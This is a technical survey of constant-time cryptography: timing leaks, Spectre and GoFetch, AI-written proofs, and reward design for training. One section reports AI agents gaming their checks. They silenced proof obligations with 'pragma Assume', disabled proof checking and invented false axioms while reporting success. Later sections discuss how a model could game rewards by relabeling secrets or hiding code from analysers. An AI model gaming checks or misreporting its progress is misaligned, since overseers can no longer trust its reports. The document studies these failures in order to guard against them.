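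An AI system built by the security company AISLE found the leak. According to AISLE's *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days*, people choose the targets and oversee the system but don't search for the vulnerabilities themselves. Memcheck could also have found this leak, since the code branches on secrets. But the tester would have needed to run the Arm version, because OpenSSL leaves this code out of builds for ordinary PCs.

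*OpenSSL's ARM64 SM2 Path Leaks a Private-Key Timing Fingerprint* (abhinavagarwal07, May 2026) reports a second leak in the same file. SM2 decryption processes the private key four bits at a time and skips an addition if all four bits are zero. Each skipped addition saves about 389 nanoseconds, so the total time shows how many of the key's 64 four-bit groups are zero. On average, this gives an attacker about three bits of information about a 256-bit key, far too little to recover it. An attacker who can observe the cache might learn more, but nobody has demonstrated that.

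The first attempted fix passed a timing test that compared two keys. The t-statistic fell from 241 to −0.29, well below any usual threshold. But when abhinavagarwal07 tested 100 keys, the running time still correlated at −0.97 with the number of zero groups, because the functions for adding and doubling points also returned early in special cases.

OpenSSL treated the second leak as an ordinary bug and did not assign it a CVE number, because its security policy excludes attacks that require access to the same physical machine. Memcheck would still report the branch, so a project's security advisories may omit violations that a constant-time checker would find.

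### Spectre and speculative constant time

All the leaks so far came from instructions that the program really executed, and the usual leakage model counts only those. Spectre, disclosed in 2018, showed that this model misses some leaks. When a processor guesses wrong at a branch, it discards the work it did on that guess, but the work leaves traces in the cache. An attacker may also be able to influence the guess. Processors had been running instructions on such guesses for more than twenty years.

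This program, adapted from Arranz-Olmos, Barthe and colleagues (2026), in *(Dis)Proving Spectre Security with Speculation-Passing Style*, is constant-time but vulnerable:

```
a[5] = secret;
...                                   (use a)
for (i = 0; i < 10; i++) a[i] = 0;
v = a[5];
x = table[v];
```

In an ordinary run, the loop erases the secret, so `v` is always 0 and the table address is public. But the processor may wrongly predict that the loop will exit before its first iteration. It then loads the secret into `v` and reads the table at an address that depends on the secret. When it detects the misprediction, it goes back and runs the loop, but the table read has already changed the cache.

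Speculative constant time extends the requirement to this discarded work. It assumes an attacker chooses every guess and requires that any two runs with the same public inputs and the same guesses produce the same log.

Speculation-passing style turns this into an ordinary constant-time question by making the guesses an extra public input. For the program above, the transformed version is roughly

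```
a[5] = secret;
...
i = 0;
log(i < 10);
while (next(guesses)) {
    a[i] = 0;
    i = i + 1;
    log(i < 10);
}
v = a[5];
x = table[v];
```

`next(guesses)` removes the next true or false value from the list and returns it. The loop follows the guesses instead of its real condition, but still logs that condition, because the processor eventually reveals it. With ten "true" guesses followed by "false", the program behaves as usual. If the first guess is "false", it skips the loop and reads the table at the secret position. Two runs with this guess and different secrets therefore have different logs, and an ordinary constant-time tool can find such runs.

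Arranz-Olmos and colleagues proved that a program is speculative constant-time exactly when its transformed version is constant-time. The log of every speculative run corresponds to the log of an ordinary run of the transformed program with the same guesses, so two speculative logs differ exactly when the corresponding ordinary logs differ.

One repair is to put a fence, an instruction that stops speculation, after every branch, but this makes programs much slower. A faster method keeps a flag that records whether the processor has guessed wrongly. In the example, the program checks after the loop whether `i` is 10 and sets the flag if it isn't. It then uses a branch-free selection to replace `v` with 0 if the flag is set. If the processor skips the loop, `i` is still 0, so the flag is set and the program reads `table[0]` whatever the secret is. The method also needs one fence at the start.

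Arranz-Olmos and colleagues checked transformed programs with EasyCrypt, Binsec/Rel and ctgrind. The programs included one that an existing type system for speculative constant time couldn't verify and a function from the TLS code known for the Lucky Thirteen attack. EasyCrypt can prove a result for every list of guesses, whereas ctgrind checks only the lists that the tester tries. A run with 30 branches has about a billion possible lists. The method mainly covers wrong guesses at branches, but they also adapted it to a variant of Spectre in which a load wrongly ignores an earlier store.

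### Hertzbleed and GoFetch

Hertzbleed, published in 2022, showed that the time taken by simple instructions such as addition can depend on the numbers they process, contrary to earlier assumptions. Bernstein and colleagues note that many processors adjust their clock speed according to power consumption, which depends partly on the data. Even if an addition always takes one clock cycle, the length of that cycle can vary, so constant-time code can take longer for some secrets than for others.

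None of the constant-time checks on code could have found this leak. A timing test on an affected processor might find it, if the test measures real time rather than clock cycles. Fixing the clock speed largely removes the leak but slows the machine.

GoFetch, published in 2024, disproved the assumption that a cache's behavior depends only on the addresses a program uses, not on the values stored there. To save time, processors fetch data that a program seems likely to need next. Most predict this from the addresses the program has already used. Apple's M-series chips, on sale since 2020, also check values in memory, and if a value resembles an address, they may fetch the data at that address. The cache can then reveal whether a secret-dependent value resembled an address, even if the program never used it as one. GoFetch used this leak to extract keys from several constant-time programs,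 including an implementation of Kyber.

### What processor makers promise

Almeida and colleagues said explicitly that their proof did not justify its leakage model, and that they relied on practitioners for that. *Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation* proposed stating the model as a promise about the processor. A contract specifies what each run of a program may reveal. Write contract(P, x) for this information when program P runs on input x, and hardware(P, x) for what an attacker can really observe. The processor satisfies the contract if

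**for every program P and all inputs x and y: if contract(P, x) = contract(P, y), then hardware(P, x) = hardware(P, y).**

This is also a requirement on pairs of runs. It divides the work between the programmer, who proves that changing the secrets doesn't change what the contract exposes, and the processor's designers, who prove the statement above. Together, the two proofs imply that the attacker sees no difference.

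A contract that exposes only the branches and addresses of ordinary execution suits a processor that doesn't speculate. A processor that speculates without protection violates this contract, and the program with the skipped loop is a counterexample. The processor's designers could offer a contract that also exposes the addresses used after wrong guesses, but programmers would then have to prove speculative constant time. Apple's prefetcher would violate this second contract too, because it leaks information about stored values.

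Arm and Intel each offer a mode that guarantees the timing of certain instructions doesn't depend on the data they process. Arm's is called Data Independent Timing (DIT), and Intel's is called Data Operand Independent Timing Mode (DOITM). A program can switch on DIT for itself, but only the operating system can switch on DOITM. Neither mode covers division, so neither would have prevented KyberSlash. They also don't hide secret-dependent branches or addresses, or stop Spectre or Hertzbleed.

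The modes help more against GoFetch, though not on every chip. DIT turns off the prefetcher on Apple's M3 but not on the M1 or M2, and DOITM turns off a similar prefetcher on some Intel processors. On an M1 or M2, cryptographic code needs another defence, such as blinding, which prevents an attacker from controlling which intermediate values resemble addresses.

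## Experiments with AI systems that write cryptographic code and proofs

AI systems can find timing leaks, as AISLE's did in OpenSSL, and they can write cryptographic code and prove theorems about it. To produce code with a trustworthy constant-time guarantee, a model must write code that doesn't leak, state the right theorem about pairs of runs, and prove it. A model may be good at one of these tasks and bad at another, but most experiments have tested only one or two of them, and few have involved timing. All the experiments below used existing models and fixed checkers, and nobody trained a model on the results.

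### A prover that can't see timing

In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had coding agents write a collection of security software in SPARK, a subset of Ada for high-integrity software. The agents ran on GPT-5.5 at first and later on Claude Opus 4.8. A human supervisor set the direction and reviewed the work but wrote no code or proofs.

The collection has 77,700 lines. SPARK's prover, GNATprove, turns each program into proof obligations, which are small claims such as "this index lies within the array", and it proved all 49,280 of them. These totals include a hash map that a person wrote, so the agents' share is about 75,900 lines and 44,241 obligations.

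For most modules, the proofs only rule out run-time errors such as overflows and out-of-bounds reads. None of the proofs covers timing, because GNATprove analyzes the values a program computes, not how it computes them. Philipp therefore built a separate pass/fail gate from TIMECOP, which tracks secret data as the program runs, and dudect, which compares running times. The agents saw the result and had to repair code that failed.

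| Module | What GNATprove established | Constant-time gate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AES | correct results | passed |
| X25519 and Ed25519 | correct results for X25519 | passed |
| ML-KEM | no run-time errors | passed |
| FrodoKEM, another post-quantum algorithm | no run-time errors | passed |
| SHA-2 and SHA-3 | correct results | none listed |
| ML-DSA | no run-time errors | none listed |
| XMSS and LMS, hash-based signatures | no run-time errors | none listed |
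| TLS 1.3, SSH and IKEv2 (used for VPNs) | no run-time errors | none listed |
| Certificate authority | no run-time errors, correct parsing | none listed |

The missing check probably matters little for SHA-2 and SHA-3, which are easy to write without secret-dependent branches or addresses. It matters more for ML-DSA, where a division in RustCrypto's code leaked, although a plain dudect test would reject even good ML-DSA code. The network protocols also lack this check. Lucky Thirteen was a leak in protocol code, but TLS 1.3 no longer uses the encryption mode it exploited.

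Philipp calls the modules that passed the gate "validated", not proven. A pass depends on someone having marked the right data as secret, and since the supervisor wrote no code, the agents presumably did this themselves. Philipp did not separately audit the generated tests, and warns that an agent that writes both the code and its tests can make the same wrong assumption in both.

FrodoKEM took about six hours of supervision, while a junior SPARK developer had needed about six weeks for a comparable version. Philipp treats this single comparison as illustrative only. Two proof obligations were too hard for the automatic solvers, and an agent proved both in the proof assistant Isabelle. One of them concerned rearranging bits in the constant-time AES code.

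### Silenced obligations and invented axioms

In the first attempt at ML-KEM, the agent couldn't get some obligations past the prover. It silenced them with `pragma Assume`, which makes GNATprove accept a condition without proof, and reported success. The effect is like this:

```
pragma Assume (I in Buffer'Range);
Buffer (I) := 0;
```

GNATprove no longer checks that `I` is a valid index, so if it ever isn't, the program has the bug that the proof was supposed to rule out.

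A human reviewer caught this, and the agent's instructions now forbid it. But the agent then began marking many pieces of code with `SPARK_Mode => Off`, which excludes them from proof. Philipp couldn't ban that setting because code that opens network connections needs it, so human reviewers still have to check for misuse.

*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong and colleagues, 2026) reports the same behaviour on a larger scale. The researchers tried their system, CryptoProver, which writes proofs for Rust code, on curve25519-dalek, an elliptic-curve library that the messaging app Signal uses. An early version reported that it had proved 97.1% of the library. An audit then found that 11 of the proofs rested on axioms that the agent had invented, and ten of these axioms were false. One stated, with no conditions, that any string of bytes is the compressed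 form of any point. Five other proofs had caused proofs elsewhere in the library to fail.

The agent's instructions prohibited new axioms and broken modules, but software enforced only the rule against changing the specification. That rule held through all 451 rounds of work. The same model, in a fresh session, proved corrected versions of all 11 properties for $45, so lack of ability wasn't the main problem. The inventions that Sun and colleagues could trace came from long sessions in which the agent kept rereading its own growing record.

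They then added automatic checks for each way of cheating they had seen or expected. For example, the software compares the list of axioms before and after each round, and rejects any round in which the agent reads old source code from version control, which might still contain the original proofs. With these checks and Claude Fable 5, CryptoProver finished the proof in 11.4 hours for $467 without adding any axioms. The same model without CryptoProver's checks and tools stopped after 7.4 hours and $1,117 and reported that it was done, but the code still had five compiler errors and two verification errors.

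People had supplied the contracts for the library's public functions, the basic facts about arithmetic and the order in which to prove things. Sun and colleagues state that their result does not cover constant-time execution. The proofs would also hold for a version of the library that branched on private keys, provided it computed the same results.

### Code written without a checker

Two studies of ordinary model-written code give a much worse picture, but they used older models and neither measured timing.

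In *CIPHER*, Manolov, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied how much asking for secure code helps. They wrote 150 Python tasks in three versions each. One version asks for something insecure, such as disabling certificate checks "for compatibility", another gives no security advice, and the third spells out good practice. They collected 2,250 programs from each of seven models and had GPT-4o look for flaws such as fixed keys or missing authentication.

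| Model | Programs with at least one reported flaw |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.7% |
| DeepSeek Coder 7B | 77.1% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 76.2% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 70.0% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 56.0% |

Asking for secure code made little difference. Across all models, the rate was 76.9% with bad advice, 74.2% with no advice and 71.7% with good advice. The ranking is hard to interpret because the scores count flaws without measuring whether a program works, so a program that does very little may score well. GPT-4o also makes mistakes, with an accuracy of about 86% on a sample of 210 programs that people checked.

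One of CIPHER's labels marks code that compares secrets with an ordinary `==`, which may stop at the first difference, as the leaky PIN check does. GPT-4o assigns this label by reading the code, without running it. Manolov and colleagues say their method can't find flaws that require side-channel measurement.

*An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code* (Elsayed, Fulton and Yang, 2026) tested 240 short encryption programs written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and DeepSeek Coder. Only 56 compiled. The most common reason for failure was a call to a library function that doesn't exist. Asking the models to answer questions about security first lowered the share of programs that compiled from 35% to 7%.

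Their analyser flagged 32 of the 56 programs (57%). All 32 handled errors in a way that lets a malformed message crash the program, but only two had critical flaws. One contained a fixed key, and the other encrypted twice with a number that must never repeat under the same key.

None of the analyser's nine rules concerns timing. The programs also call existing Rust libraries for the ciphers, so whether the encryption runs in constant time depends mostly on those libraries. Neither study therefore measures how often ciphers that a model writes from scratch leak secrets through timing.

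### Proving a theorem that someone else has stated

The best evidence that models can prove theorems about two runs is *ShannonProver* (Ma, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), a system that writes proofs in EasyCrypt. Cryptographers often prove a scheme secure by comparing "games", programs in which an attacker interacts with the scheme. One game might encrypt with the output of ChaCha20 and the next with truly random bytes. The proof shows that an attacker can hardly tell neighbouring games apart, and ends with a game that the attacker obviously can't win.

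EasyCrypt proves many of these steps in relational Hoare logic. The rules are the same as in a constant-time proof, but the two programs being compared are usually different games rather than two copies of one program.

The data consists of more than 1,600 lemmas from existing EasyCrypt projects. They range from textbook schemes to the proofs for ML-KEM and other post-quantum standards. The work is divided as follows:

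- A person writes the scheme, the definition of security, the assumptions and the main theorem.
- One agent breaks the main theorem into intermediate games and lemmas. It can add to the file only in a marked region, so it can't weaken the theorem.
- Other agents prove the lemmas step by step. If they get stuck, they report back, and the first agent may restate the lemma or split it.
- EasyCrypt checks every step, and then checks the finished file again from the beginning.

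Ma and colleagues tested the lemma-proving part on 40 sampled lemmas, using Claude Opus 4.8. A single agent proved all the routine lemmas, which mostly require working through code. The harder ones require finding an invariant that relates two runs, or justifying a move from one game to the next. A single agent proved 67% of these, and several agents exploring different routes proved 90%.

They also tried whole projects:

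| Project | What the agents received | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChaCha20-Poly1305, used in TLS | the experts' lemmas, without proofs | all proved within a day, for $234 |
| ChaCha20-Poly1305 | only the specification and main theorem | complete proof in 5 hours, for about $420 |
| MEE-CBC | the specification, three main theorems and a verified library | all three proved, in 23–41 minutes each |
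| CMAC, an authentication code | 333 statements from the original proof | models proved 299, but not the main theorem |

The newer Claude Opus 5 planned the lemmas for the complete ChaCha20-Poly1305 proof. Opus 5 also completed the proof in 8 hours when it ran by itself in an ordinary coding tool, while Opus 4.8 failed. The special machinery may therefore matter less as models improve.

Some of the agents' invariants were better than the experts'. One lemma states that a loop encrypts a message correctly, block by block. The human proof used an invariant about the number of blocks left, which led to a lot of arithmetic and took 23 lines. The agent's proof took seven lines. Its invariant was that the ciphertext so far, followed by the encryption of the remaining message, equals the encryption of the whole message. Agents also made poor choices. In one run without ShannonProver's extra guidance,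 an agent found the right lemma about a procedure call, then replaced the call with the procedure's code, so the lemma no longer applied. The failed attempt took 35 minutes.

The original proofs for ChaCha20-Poly1305 and MEE-CBC come with EasyCrypt as public examples, so the models may have seen them in training. The CMAC proofs had apparently never been public, so the 299 successes there are more convincing. However, 60 of them reuse a proof that a model had found for a matching statement.

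MEE-CBC is the most interesting case for timing because Lucky Thirteen attacked this combination of authentication code, padding and CBC encryption. The development that Ma and colleagues used comes from the project in which Almeida and colleagues proved a C implementation secure against an observer who sees branches and addresses. But the agents' three theorems are about message confidentiality, rejection of forgeries and correct decryption. None of them involves branches, addresses or time, so they wouldn't rule out a leak like the one Lucky Thirteen exploited.

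In *S2N-BIGNUM-BENCH*, Rao, Lee and colleagues (2026) took 2,284 theorems about machine code from Amazon's s2n-bignum library, removed the proofs and asked a model to write new ones for HOL Light. All the theorems concern functional correctness or facts that support it. Rao and colleagues mention the library's constant-time theorems only as a possible extension.

GPT-5.3-Codex proved 121 theorems, or 5.3%, and none of the 859 that state that a whole routine is correct. These figures are probably a poor guide to current systems. The model was given only the statement to prove and one attempt, and it couldn't run HOL Light and read the error messages. Two thirds of its answers weren't valid proof expressions. No newer score seems to have been published, but AI systems have improved quickly at formal proof since March. On Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026), a test of machine-checked mathematical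 proofs, four systems had reached 100% by October 29.

Constant-time theorems may well be easier for models than the correctness theorems in this benchmark, because a relational proof of constant time mostly needs the simple invariants that ct-verif already finds automatically. A model that can find the invariants for ChaCha20-Poly1305 should be able to complete many of these proofs, if the code is constant-time and someone has stated the theorem correctly.

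### Stating the right theorem

A proof assistant can't check whether a theorem is the one we need. For example, the proofs for libshrincs, a C library released in August 2026, don't cover timing. The library implements a one-time signature scheme that is part of a proposal for Bitcoin. People wrote the C code, and language models wrote most of the proofs under human guidance. One proof shows that the code computes what its specification requires, and the other shows, roughly, that forging a signature is no easier than breaking at least one of six assumptions about hash functions.

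Late in the project, the developers found that four of the six assumptions were false as written, because a two-line program could break each one every time. The theorem was still true, and the proof assistant had correctly accepted it, but a bound based on an assumption that anyone can break gives no information about how hard forgery is. The developers have corrected the four assumptions and warn that there may be other mistakes.

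They found the problem while writing a guide for reviewers. The security proof is about 13,400 lines long, but a reviewer needs to read only a few hundred lines of definitions, assumptions and theorem statements, because the proof assistant checks the rest.

Philipp's agents made comparable mistakes in code that passed every proof. Their SSH program derived its keys by hashing four values, two of them in the wrong order. No proof obligation covered the order, so GNATprove did not detect the mistake. The program completed the opening exchange with OpenSSH, a widely used SSH program, and failed only at the first encrypted packet. In FrodoKEM, the agents wrote an encoding step that was correct only for the smallest version of the algorithm. The official test values for the larger versions revealed the error.

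Tests like these catch mistakes that make the program's output wrong. They can't reveal a mistake in a constant-time theorem, because leaky code produces the same output as code that doesn't leak. Suppose a model has to state noninterference for a decryption routine and lists the private key among the public inputs. The theorem then compares only runs with the same key. If the routine has no other secret input, the theorem is true of every deterministic program, including one that branches on every bit of the key. The proof would be easy, and the proof assistant would accept it. People make smaller versions of this mistake too, such as the wrong label that at first hid the second KyberSlash leak.

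A proof may fail because the model stated the wrong theorem or because it is bad at proving, so an experiment that measures how often models state the wrong theorem has to separate the two abilities. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) does this for six models. It uses human-written specifications to identify the model that proves theorems most reliably, and then examines specifications written by models. Nobody seems to have published a similar experiment on constant-time theorems, in which a model would have to decide which data is secret and what the observer can see.

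## Using two-run checks as training rewards

In reinforcement learning, a language model makes several attempts at each task, software scores every attempt, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like those that scored well. For code, the usual score comes from running each program on hidden test cases. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) notes that this avoids expensive human annotation, which would be impractical at the scale involved. One training run described below made 50 passes through 655 tasks, with eight attempts at each task per pass, so software had to score 262,000 programs.

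Many recent experiments use an algorithm called GRPO, which compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same task. If they all get the same score, the model learns nothing from that task. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, works out how often a task is informative. If each of K attempts succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that a group contains both successes and failures is

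**1 − pᴷ − (1 − p)ᴷ.**

Eight attempts have a 99% chance of including both a success and a failure if half of all attempts succeed, but only an 8% chance if one in a hundred does. A reward is therefore of little use if nearly every program earns it or nearly none does. It also has to take little compute, and it must still measure security after the model has learned the easiest ways to increase it.

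### Security rewards so far

Manolov and colleagues found that asking models for secure code made little difference, and they called for stronger training signals. The simplest candidate is an existing tool that searches source code for risky patterns. *SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) used Bandit, a tool of this kind for Python. Its reward weighted functional correctness at 60% and a clean Bandit report at 40%. In a small evaluation with 20 tasks per model, Bandit found nothing wrong with any program, so every model got the same security score. For one of the trained models, 17 of the 20 programs counted as clean even though they weren't valid Python.

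Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, rejected such tools as too slow for thousands of programs per training step, unable to detect many kinds of flaw, and often unable to handle code that doesn't compile by itself. Instead, they trained a second language model to read each program and check for a particular type of flaw, chosen in advance to suit the task. A program gets 2 points if this model classifies it as secure and 0 otherwise.

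The judging model often makes mistakes. Averaged over four benchmarks, it found 81% of the flawed programs, and 59% of its alarms were correct. These results are still slightly better overall than GPT-4.1's.

A model could avoid flaws by writing an empty program, so Wu and colleagues added two further rewards. One penalises programs much shorter or longer than those the model wrote before training, and the other rewards programs with a structure similar to those earlier ones. Their system, SecCoderX, raised a combined measure of safety and correctness by about 10%, whereas earlier training methods had lowered it by 14–54%. The structure reward might be unsuitable for constant-time code, because replacing a table lookup with arithmetic can change a program's structure completely.

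### FALCON

Le, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, base their reward on what programs do under attack. Their system is called FALCON and has nothing to do with the Falcon signature scheme. A language model writes attack scripts, called probes, without saying what result it expects. FALCON runs each probe against the program and records a trace containing inputs, return values, exceptions and side effects such as the files touched. It then judges the trace by these rules, in order:

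1. If the program crashed with a memory error, the trace is insecure.
2. If any of 21 detectors finds evidence of a successful attack, the trace is insecure.
3. If simple rules find nothing suspicious, the trace is secure.
4. Otherwise, the trace is uncertain.

A program is insecure if any of its traces is insecure. If no probe produces a usable trace, the verdict is "no evidence". When a model repairs code with FALCON's help, the same model decides the uncertain cases in a separate call. During training, the security reward is 0 for an insecure program and 1 for everything else, including uncertain cases and those with no evidence. Le and colleagues chose this because repeatedly penalizing correct code could push the model towards writing defensive programs that don't work.

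The first experiment compared four kinds of feedback on 119 programming tasks. GPT-5.4-mini wrote a program for each task and revised it over five rounds. Separate hidden tests measured how many programs were both correct and secure.

| Source of feedback | Change in its own security score | Change on the hidden tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FALCON | +33.3 points | +25.2 points |
| CodeQL, a static analyser | +5.0 | +6.7 |
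| Language model judging the source code | +16.0 | 0 |
| Security tests with answers written by a model | +11.8 | −1.7 |

The judge's score rose by 16.0 points over five rounds of revision, without any training, although the programs did no better on the hidden tests.

Le and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two small models with six different security rewards. REAL uses a static analyser, and SecCodePRM is a learned model that scores code. In each case, half the reward came from unit tests. The scores below are the percentages of programs that were correct and secure on 164 tasks that the models hadn't trained on.

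| Security reward | 3-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| REAL | 38.75 | 57.13 |
| SecCodePRM | 29.46 | 54.50 |
| REAL and SecCodePRM | 38.01 | 56.89 |
| FALCON | 49.27 | 68.70 |
| FALCON and REAL | 57.25 | 70.87 |
| FALCON and SecCodePRM | 51.95 | 77.26 |

Every model improved on its own training reward. With REAL or SecCodePRM alone, the smaller model's hidden score eventually fell while its training reward kept rising. Averaging these two rewards didn't help, but averaging either with FALCON did. Evidence from real runs therefore seems much harder to game than judgements of the source code, at least for small models and common flaws.

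None of this covers timing. FALCON's appendix lists all 21 detectors, and each checks a single trace for evidence, such as the attacker's text in a command or a planted secret in the output. The two cryptographic detectors check for forbidden algorithms and short keys. One rule for clearing cryptographic code checks that several calls gave different outputs, but no rule compares runs with different secrets. The attacking model's instructions also prohibit probes that depend on the clock, because their results wouldn't be repeatable. The early-stopping PIN check would therefore get the full security reward.

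FALCON could probably support a two-run check. A probe is a script, so it could call the program twice with the same guess and different PINs, which is self-composition as a test. FALCON would also have to record branches and memory addresses, and someone would have to write a detector that compares the two logs.

### Proofs as rewards

A proof checker covers all inputs, which makes it an appealing source of rewards. Tan tested this approach with Dafny, a language in which each routine has a contract and an automatic verifier checks the code against it. A program that passed the verifier earned 1 point, and one that only compiled earned 0.1. The average score on held-out tasks rose from 2.2% to a peak of 58.1%.

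Tan then read some of the programs. One contract, for a puzzle about packing, required only that the answer not be negative, and the model's program returned 0. Another contract included a helper function that computed the answer, and the model's program called it. Dafny had correctly verified both programs against contracts that didn't express the task.

After Tan removed tasks with bad contracts, 1,149 of 2,334 remained, and they were much harder. A new run on these tasks finished at 9.7%. In a later experiment, the model could see the verifier's error messages and try up to four times, and it solved 31.1% of the held-out tasks. That experiment also used a larger model, so the improvement can't all come from the error messages. Nearly all the successes came on the first attempt. After a failure, the model often submitted an almost empty program.

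A contract for constant-time code avoids one of Tan's problems. It requires the logs from two runs to be equal, whatever the routine computes, so software can generate it from the list of secret inputs. Nobody has to specify the right answer, so there is no answer to leak. But the contract is too weak if a secret input is labeled public, and a routine that does nothing satisfies it.

### Rewards for properties of several runs

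Nobody seems to have trained a model to write code with a reward for constant time or noninterference. A literature search in December 2026 found no such experiment.

*HypRL* (Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour, 2025) does turn HyperLTL formulas into rewards, but for agents that move around a map. In its main example, a firefighter must put out fires and a medic must rescue victims. The formula requires that for every path the firefighter takes, there is a path for the medic that keeps the two close together and never enters a burning area. HypRL handles "there is" by training the medic's network to choose a path that depends on the firefighter's. It then scores how close the paths come to satisfying the formula, instead of marking it true or false. The score for "A and B" is the smaller of their two scores, and the score for "always A" is A's lowest score at any step. On one map, agents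 trained this way reached their goals in 7.6 steps on average, against 28.0 for the same learning algorithm without HypRL.

Noninterference for deterministic programs uses only "for all" quantifiers, so it wouldn't need the first of these techniques. The second could give a program partial credit for each matching log entry, but that would be a poor measure of security, because a program with one leaky branch among a thousand harmless ones would get nearly full credit even if that branch revealed the key.

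*Decentralized Planning Using Probabilistic Hyperproperties* (2025) comes closer to secrecy. Its logic can require that an observer can't work out an agent's current or initial state. But the paper is also about the movements of agents, not programs written by a model.

*ZeroLeak* (2023) used a two-run check to give a model feedback on its code, but not to train it. GPT-4 wrote an implementation of AES, and Microwalk, a tool that compares recorded runs, found 11 leaky lines in the functions used for encryption and 18 more in those used only for decryption. Given these results, GPT-4 repaired four of the five leaky functions, which suggests that a model can use this information.

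### A reward for a constant-time routine

A reward could combine several of the checks described earlier. Suppose a task gives the model a routine's name, its inputs, a label for each input (public or secret) and a description of what the routine should compute. The task also fixes the compiler, the processor and the leakage model, which here covers branches, memory addresses and division. The model writes the code, and the scoring software takes these steps:

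1. Run hidden functional tests. If any fails, the reward is 0.
2. Run the compiled program on pairs of inputs with the same public data and different secrets, and record what the leakage model exposes. If any two logs differ, the reward is 0.
3. Run a sound taint analysis, such as CT-LLVM in proof mode, with the given labels. If the program passes, the reward is 1.
4. If the taint analysis rejects the program, ask the model for a relational proof. The reward is 1 if a proof checker accepts the proof and 0 otherwise.

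These are the results for six attempts at the PIN check, with 50 random pairs in the second step:

| Attempt | Functional tests | Pairs of runs | Taint analysis | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stops at the first wrong digit | pass | logs differ | not needed | 0 |
| Combines all digits without secret branches | pass | no difference | passes | 1 |
| The same, but the compiler adds a secret branch | pass | logs differ | not needed | 0 |
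| Takes an extra branch if the PIN is 7391 | pass | probably no difference | rejects | 0 |
| Contains a harmless branch on `pin - pin` | pass | no difference | rejects | 1, with a proof |
| Always returns false | fail | not needed | not needed | 0 |

The attempt with the branch for 7391 shows why FALCON's rule would be unsuitable here. Fifty random pairs would expose that branch only about 1% of the time. If uncertain programs got the full reward, training would not discourage the branch.

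Comparing pairs of runs is mainly useful for catching leaks that the compiler adds after the taint analysis. It can still miss such a leak if the compiler turns a mask into a branch whose condition is rarely true. Zhang and Barthe's stricter rule for `select` instructions could catch these cases, but it also rejects a lot of good code.

At first, a model might almost never earn this reward. Tan's formula suggests starting with tasks that the model solves fairly often, such as repairing one leaky line in an otherwise finished routine. The alternative is to give partial credit for code that passes the functional tests, but Tan found that partial credit for compiling encouraged programs that compiled but did little else.

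### The cost of a million checks

CT-LLVM took 5.5 seconds to analyse 41 functions in Kyber512. A million checks of that length would take about 1,500 processor-hours, which would cost about $75 at five cents per processor-hour. Checking a single routine each time should cost less.

The other checks vary more. The table uses running times from earlier sections and two assumed routines for the timing test. The measurements come from different machines and programs, so only large differences are meaningful.

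| Check | Time for one | Processor-hours for a million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CT-LLVM on Kyber512 | 5.5 seconds | 1,500 |
| 500,000 timings of a routine that takes 10 microseconds | 5 seconds | 1,400 |
| 500,000 timings of a routine that takes 1 millisecond | 8 minutes | 139,000 |
| ct-verif on OpenSSL's TLS decryption code | 30 seconds | 8,300 |
| ct-verif on Curve25519 | 8 minutes | 133,000 |

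Timing a short routine seems to take little compute, but Njungle and colleagues point out that background tasks make accurate timing very difficult, and training servers normally run many programs at once. Even careful measurements give some wrong rewards. With its false-alarm rate of 2.7%, RTLF would wrongly penalize 27,000 out of a million constant-time programs, while dudect would miss about half of the small leaks.

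Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for fast code in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* and found that measurement noise and other small problems could overwhelm the reward. Training then produced programs that were barely faster and failed more often. After they calibrated the test environment and changed the reward and the learning algorithm, the share of a 7-billion-parameter model's programs that met a strict speed target rose from 18.0% to 31.3%. A timing reward can therefore work, but a leak of a few cycles is probably harder to detect than a faster algorithm.

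The table's times for proofs include the search for loop invariants, which ct-verif does itself. If the model has to write the proof, generating it will probably take more compute than checking it. Checking proofs during training is feasible, since Tan's first experiment called the Dafny verifier about 200,000 times.

Delay may matter more than total compute, because training can't continue until the scores arrive. FALCON's experiments scored 512 programs at each step. On 64 processors, that many taint analyses at 5.5 seconds each take 44 seconds, while proofs at eight minutes each take more than an hour. So it makes sense to try the taint analysis first and attempt a proof only when it fails.

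### How the reward could go wrong

Some correct code would get no reward. For example, CT-LLVM flagged the rejection sampling in Kyber512. A model trained on that verdict might stop redrawing out-of-range numbers and instead force them into range with a remainder operation. That makes some numbers more likely than others, which can weaken a cipher, and ordinary functional tests might not detect the change. Labeling the seed for Kyber's sampling as public, which it is, would solve this case. For other false positives, the scoring software could try a more precise tool such as CT-Prover before requiring a proof.

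Using code that the tool can't analyse, such as assembly, is a more attractive way to cheat. If such code counted as secure, a model could earn the full reward by moving a leaky loop into a few lines of assembly. Such code should therefore earn no reward, and the training tasks shouldn't require it. This means the reward couldn't train a model to write assembly routines like those in s2n-bignum, because checking them would require a proof about machine code.

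A model could also change the labels. If the PIN is labelled public, the early-stopping loop counts as constant-time. Tan's software guarded against the equivalent trick in Dafny by comparing each contract with the original and giving no reward if the model had changed it. It also gave no reward if the program contained a command that switches verification off. These safeguards are easy to adapt to constant-time code, where the labels can stay in a file that the model can't edit. Philipp's agents silenced proof obligations when nothing stopped them, so telling the model to leave the labels alone wouldn't be enough.

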